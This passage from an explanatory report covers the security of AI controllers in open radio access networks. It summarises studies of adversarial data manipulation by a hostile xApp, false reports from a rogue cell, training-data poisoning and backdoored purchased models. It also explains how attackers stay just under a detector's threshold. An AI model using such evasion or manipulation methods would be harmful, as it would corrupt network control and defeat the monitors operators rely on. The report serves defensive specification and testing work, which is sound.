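Farooq and Zhu also measure how well a network contains damage. If one of an operator's four slices (virtual networks) fails and the worst losses in the other three are 0%, 10% and 20%, the average loss is 10%, so the slice isolation index is 0.9. An index of 1 would mean that the other slices had no losses.

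Two more measures apply to the AI itself. Accuracy under attack is the share of its decisions that are right while the attack is running. If the controller made 600 decisions in the first ten minutes and 180 were right, its accuracy was 30%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest reports that the detector flags. If the detector checked each of the 100 cells once a minute for a month and raised 432 false alarms, the rate would be only 0.01%. But that is still about 14 false alarms a day, which could explain why the staff took four minutes to act on a real alarm.

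### Where AI sits in a mobile network

In an open radio access network (O-RAN), radio equipment from several vendors connects through standard interfaces. The RAN Intelligent Controller has two parts. The faster one uses programs called xApps to make decisions every 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and can affect hundreds or thousands of connections. The slower one runs programs called rApps, which set policies and train models over longer periods.

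AI also works deeper in the network. 3GPP, which writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, has defined an analytics function for the 5G core that can predict load and detect unusual behaviour. Edge nodes near the antennas run models for vehicles and factories. Management agents, some based on language models, can create and adjust slices. An error in a fast radio controller can disrupt calls within a second, while a management agent's error may take longer to show but affect a whole slice.

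Operators do not always train these models themselves. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), the market for ready-trained xApps is growing because many operators cannot afford to train a good one. A purchased model may contain a backdoor that normal testing does not trigger.

### What attacks did to radio controllers

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built a small laboratory network with one base station, one user device, a jammer and a controller. An xApp used recent radio data to decide whether the jammer was active. If it was, the controller switched to a setting that adapts to interference. Otherwise, the network used the fastest setting it could.

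The researchers then added a hostile xApp with access to the same database. It made small changes to the stored data so that a jammed signal would look clean. Its simpler method moved every input number by the same small amount, up or down, whichever made the answer "no jammer" more likely. The other method repeated this in smaller steps. The attacker knew the model completely.

At the largest change tested, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for a model that used images of the radio signal, and from 97.9% to 3.7% for one that used four performance figures. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the attacker was effectively choosing the answers. The device's data rate fell and more blocks of data arrived with errors. The simpler attack did slightly more harm to the live network, a difference that a test on stored data would have missed. Chiejina and colleagues attribute it to speed, since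 the other attack took longer to alter the newest data.

A cell can also send false reports. Its operator may have a motive, because some shared networks pay operators according to how many phones their cells serve. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) studied a controller that forecasts the service each phone would get from nearby cells and moves phones accordingly. The attacker trained an imitation of the forecasting model and used it to find false reports that made its own cell look attractive. On average, the cell received 248.5% more phones than it should have, or about three and a half times its fair share.

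### Which defences researchers measured

Chiejina and colleagues defended their xApp with distillation. They first trained a teacher model to give softer probabilities instead of near-certain answers, then trained a student model of the same size partly on the teacher's answers. Under attack, the student's accuracy was 96% with signal pictures and 98.3% with performance figures, and service returned to about its normal level. A full cycle from measurement to command took 546 milliseconds with signal pictures and 56 milliseconds with performance figures, both within the one-second limit.

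Distillation also beat adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data. However, the comparison may be unfair, because adversarial training used changes of 0.02 while the attacks used changes of up to 0.1.

The attack worked because one xApp could overwrite data that another relied on. A simpler remedy would be for the database to let each xApp write only its own data, so that this attack would fail however fragile the model was. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes a proposal to use attestation on running xApps, which could reveal one that someone has modified but would not help against one that was hostile from the start.

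Some systems also lack basic protections. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites a test in which policy servers, including those of two open-source controllers, often lacked support for standard encryption and access control. An attacker between the two controllers could then read or change policies without fooling any AI.

Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector called MARRS to catch the dishonest cell. It learns what each cell's honest reports look like in the context of the other cells, tries to reconstruct each new report, and flags the report if the reconstruction differs too much from it. MARRS reached 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978.

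Those two figures alone do not show whether MARRS would be practical. If they describe the same test, about 18% of the reports were malicious, and the detector misjudged 0.8% of all reports. If every mistake was a false alarm, the detector flagged about 1% of honest reports, which would mean roughly 840 false alarms per cell per day at one report a second. If every mistake was a missed attack, there would be no false alarms. A specification should therefore state the false-alarm rate separately.

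Losada and colleagues tested a defence against poisoned training data. It divides the data into groups, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so a poisoned example can affect only one model. Using more groups made the attack less effective but reduced accuracy, because each model had less training data. With a fifth of the data poisoned, they chose 15 groups, which kept accuracy above 80%.

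If all 15 models would otherwise agree, an attacker needs at least eight poisoned examples to change the vote. But poisoning a fifth of the 50,000 training images gives the attacker 10,000, enough to put hundreds in every group. The result with that many poisoned images therefore shows only how the defence performed against one attack and doesn't guarantee that it would withstand others. The vote also requires running 15 models for every decision, and Losada and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measure the energy that defences use.

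These experiments differ in how much of a real network they included.

| Experiment | Real parts | Simulated or substitute parts |
|---|---|---|
| Chiejina and colleagues | Radio signals and a working control loop | A simplified controller, with one user device |
| Aizikovich and colleagues | O-RAN controller software | The radio network, including cells and phones |
| Losada and colleagues | Computers and their power use | Standard photographs instead of network data |

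An earlier study, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (2023), attacked an xApp in a laboratory but used synthetic 5G data to estimate the effect on service. None of the four provides field evidence from a public network. Farooq and Zhu describe real attacks on telecom companies, including intrusions in Ukraine in 2022 and fake base stations that collect subscribers' data, but these did not target AI models. The laboratory results show that attacks on controllers can work, but not how often they would succeed against an operator's full defences.

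### A specification for one network

The following specification is for the invented 100-cell network. It uses the first table's assumptions about faulty nodes, the attacker, honest differences and trusted parts. The figures are illustrative, and an operator would set its own.

| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | In a 30-day month without attacks, service is below 95% of normal for at most 43 minutes | Monthly service records |
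| Robustness | With five hostile cells or one hostile xApp, service stays above 90%, and no cell attracts more than 10% extra phones | Attacks by testers who know the defences |
| Resilience | If all the AI models fail or turn hostile, service stays above 60%. An alarm sounds within 1 minute, fixed rules take over within 2, and service is back to 95% within 15. The area lost is at most 4 minutes, and full service returns within a day | Fault injection every three months |
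| Trust | No xApp can write another's data. The controller checks each xApp's software every hour and can cut it off within a minute. It wrongly isolates at most one honest cell a month | Permission tests, attestation records and a review of every isolation |

The outage described earlier would fail the resilience requirement on depth, detection, switchover, recovery time and area.

The resilience line covers the loss of all the AI, whatever the cause. Nobody can list every future attack, but an operator can switch off the models and check whether the fixed rules work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related approach, in which designers define the conditions in which a system may operate, detect when it has left them, and then fall back to safe behaviour. In this network, the 60% floor also depends on base stations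 refusing extreme commands. Otherwise, a hostile controller could switch off most cells during the two minutes before the fixed rules take over.

### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, they must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which may involve backups and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

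Tamponi and colleagues point out that Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no thresholds or test methods. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires them to state its robustness and cybersecurity, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. But without a common test, one provider may measure robustness only against weak attacks while another uses strong ones. Nolte et al. also find shortcomings in Article 15 in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

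Article 15's duty to resist manipulation refers to "unauthorised third parties", which fits networks of nodes poorly because an authorised member can also be dishonest. In Aizikovich and colleagues' experiment, the dishonest cell that sent false reports was an authorised member of the network. A court might still regard its reports as unauthorised, but a specification for a shared network should cover dishonest members explicitly.

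Article 15 does not apply to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in regulated products, it is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to missing standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow such standards are legally presumed to comply.

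An existing technical report on neural networks is not much help because, according to Tamponi and colleagues, it describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances", which is impossible to achieve or to confirm by testing. They propose general standards that define shared terms, supported by separate standards for particular uses and a regularly updated collection of tests.

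Many network controllers may fall outside Article 15. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of draft European Commission guidelines, explains that AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk only if its maker intends it as a "safety component" and it meets further conditions. The Commission gives the example of AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An xApp that only balances traffic would be harder to fit into that category, even if an ambulance service depended on the network.

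Other official texts also leave the operator to set numerical thresholds. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists reliability, security and resilience among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and calls for organisations to measure and manage their risks, but it does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. They require security testing before release but do not specify what results count as a pass.

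The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) framework for 6G, Recommendation M.2160 (2023), gives a research target of between 99.999% and 99.99999% for the reliability of the radio link. It names security and resilience as a capability but sets no figure for it. 3GPP is still studying 6G and has not finished its first 6G specifications. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group, has its own security requirements, and *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) cites the twelfth version.

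Al-Refai and colleagues found that communication networks, power systems, vehicles and high-performance computing all lack standard trust tests. An operator that wants to limit the number of cells that report false data, or the area lost in an outage, will therefore have to write that limit into its own contracts.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection, which engineers often call chaos engineering, means deliberately causing failures to see how a system responds. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which turns the law's requirements into checks, recommends it in settings that resemble normal operation, along with testing under extreme loads and monitoring for changes in the data.

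A test starts with a measure of normal service and a prediction. For example, the operator might predict that service will stay above 95% if reports from ten cells arrive two seconds late, because the controller should ignore reports that old. The operator then delays the reports in a small part of the network, compares that part with the rest, and stops the test if service falls below a set limit. Other tests could crash the controller, freeze a sensor's readings or restore a model from its backup. Each test produces a resilience curve that the operator can compare directly with the specification.

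Some problems appear only when faults occur together. Twenty kinds of fault make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and differences in timing and location add more cases. The operator can test only some of these, so it should start with combinations that a single cause could produce, such as a controller and its backup both stopping in a power cut. Automated tools can also send large numbers of malformed messages to an interface, a method called fuzzing. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* describes such tools for the link between the fast controller and the radio equipment.

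### Testing against someone who knows the defence

Attackers, unlike random faults, adjust to a defence. Suppose a detector flags any cell that overstates its quality by more than 20%. In a test with 100 false reports, each overstating quality by 50%, the detector would catch them all. An attacker who knew the threshold would overstate quality by 19% and never trigger an alarm.

More tests of the same kind would not solve this. If 100 attacks chosen at random from the tester's collection all fail, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the attacks in that collection would succeed. But an attacker does not choose at random from the collection, and needs only one method that works.

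Chiejina and colleagues, for example, tested the distillation defence against two attacks and left several others to future work, including one by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner reported that their attack had a 100% success rate against an earlier form of distillation. The two attacks that Chiejina and colleagues used follow the model's gradient, the direction in which its answer changes fastest. Distillation can make that gradient almost vanish, so these attacks fail even though harmful inputs still exist. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead uses the model's scores before they are converted to probabilities. Their result may not carry over to the radio controller, which used a somewhat different training method, but the 96% and 98.3% figures are weak evidence until someone tests their attack on it.

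Training on known attacks has a similar weakness. The survey *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that a model can fit the known examples too closely and become less robust to new attacks.

In attacker-aware testing, the testers get the model, the detector and the thresholds, and design an attack for that defence. For MARRS, they would search for false reports that attract as many phones as possible while keeping the reconstruction error below the alarm threshold. They should also try attacks that do not use gradients, and check that a very large change to the data defeats the model, because if it doesn't, the attack probably has a bug.

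Tests against attackers who know how a defence works are easy to do badly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose designers had tried to test them this way. It therefore helps to use testers who did not build the defence and who have a reason to break it. They also need to repeat the tests after each retraining, because the new model may have different weaknesses.

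A failed attack shows only that these testers did not find a way in. They should also attack the assumptions behind any mathematical guarantee. If a proof holds for up to five cells that send false information, the testers should try to take over a sixth, perhaps through a password or software update that several cells share. Their report should give the worst result they achieved and the people, time and access they used. For example, it might state that four people with full access to the code spent three weeks and could not push service below 91%.
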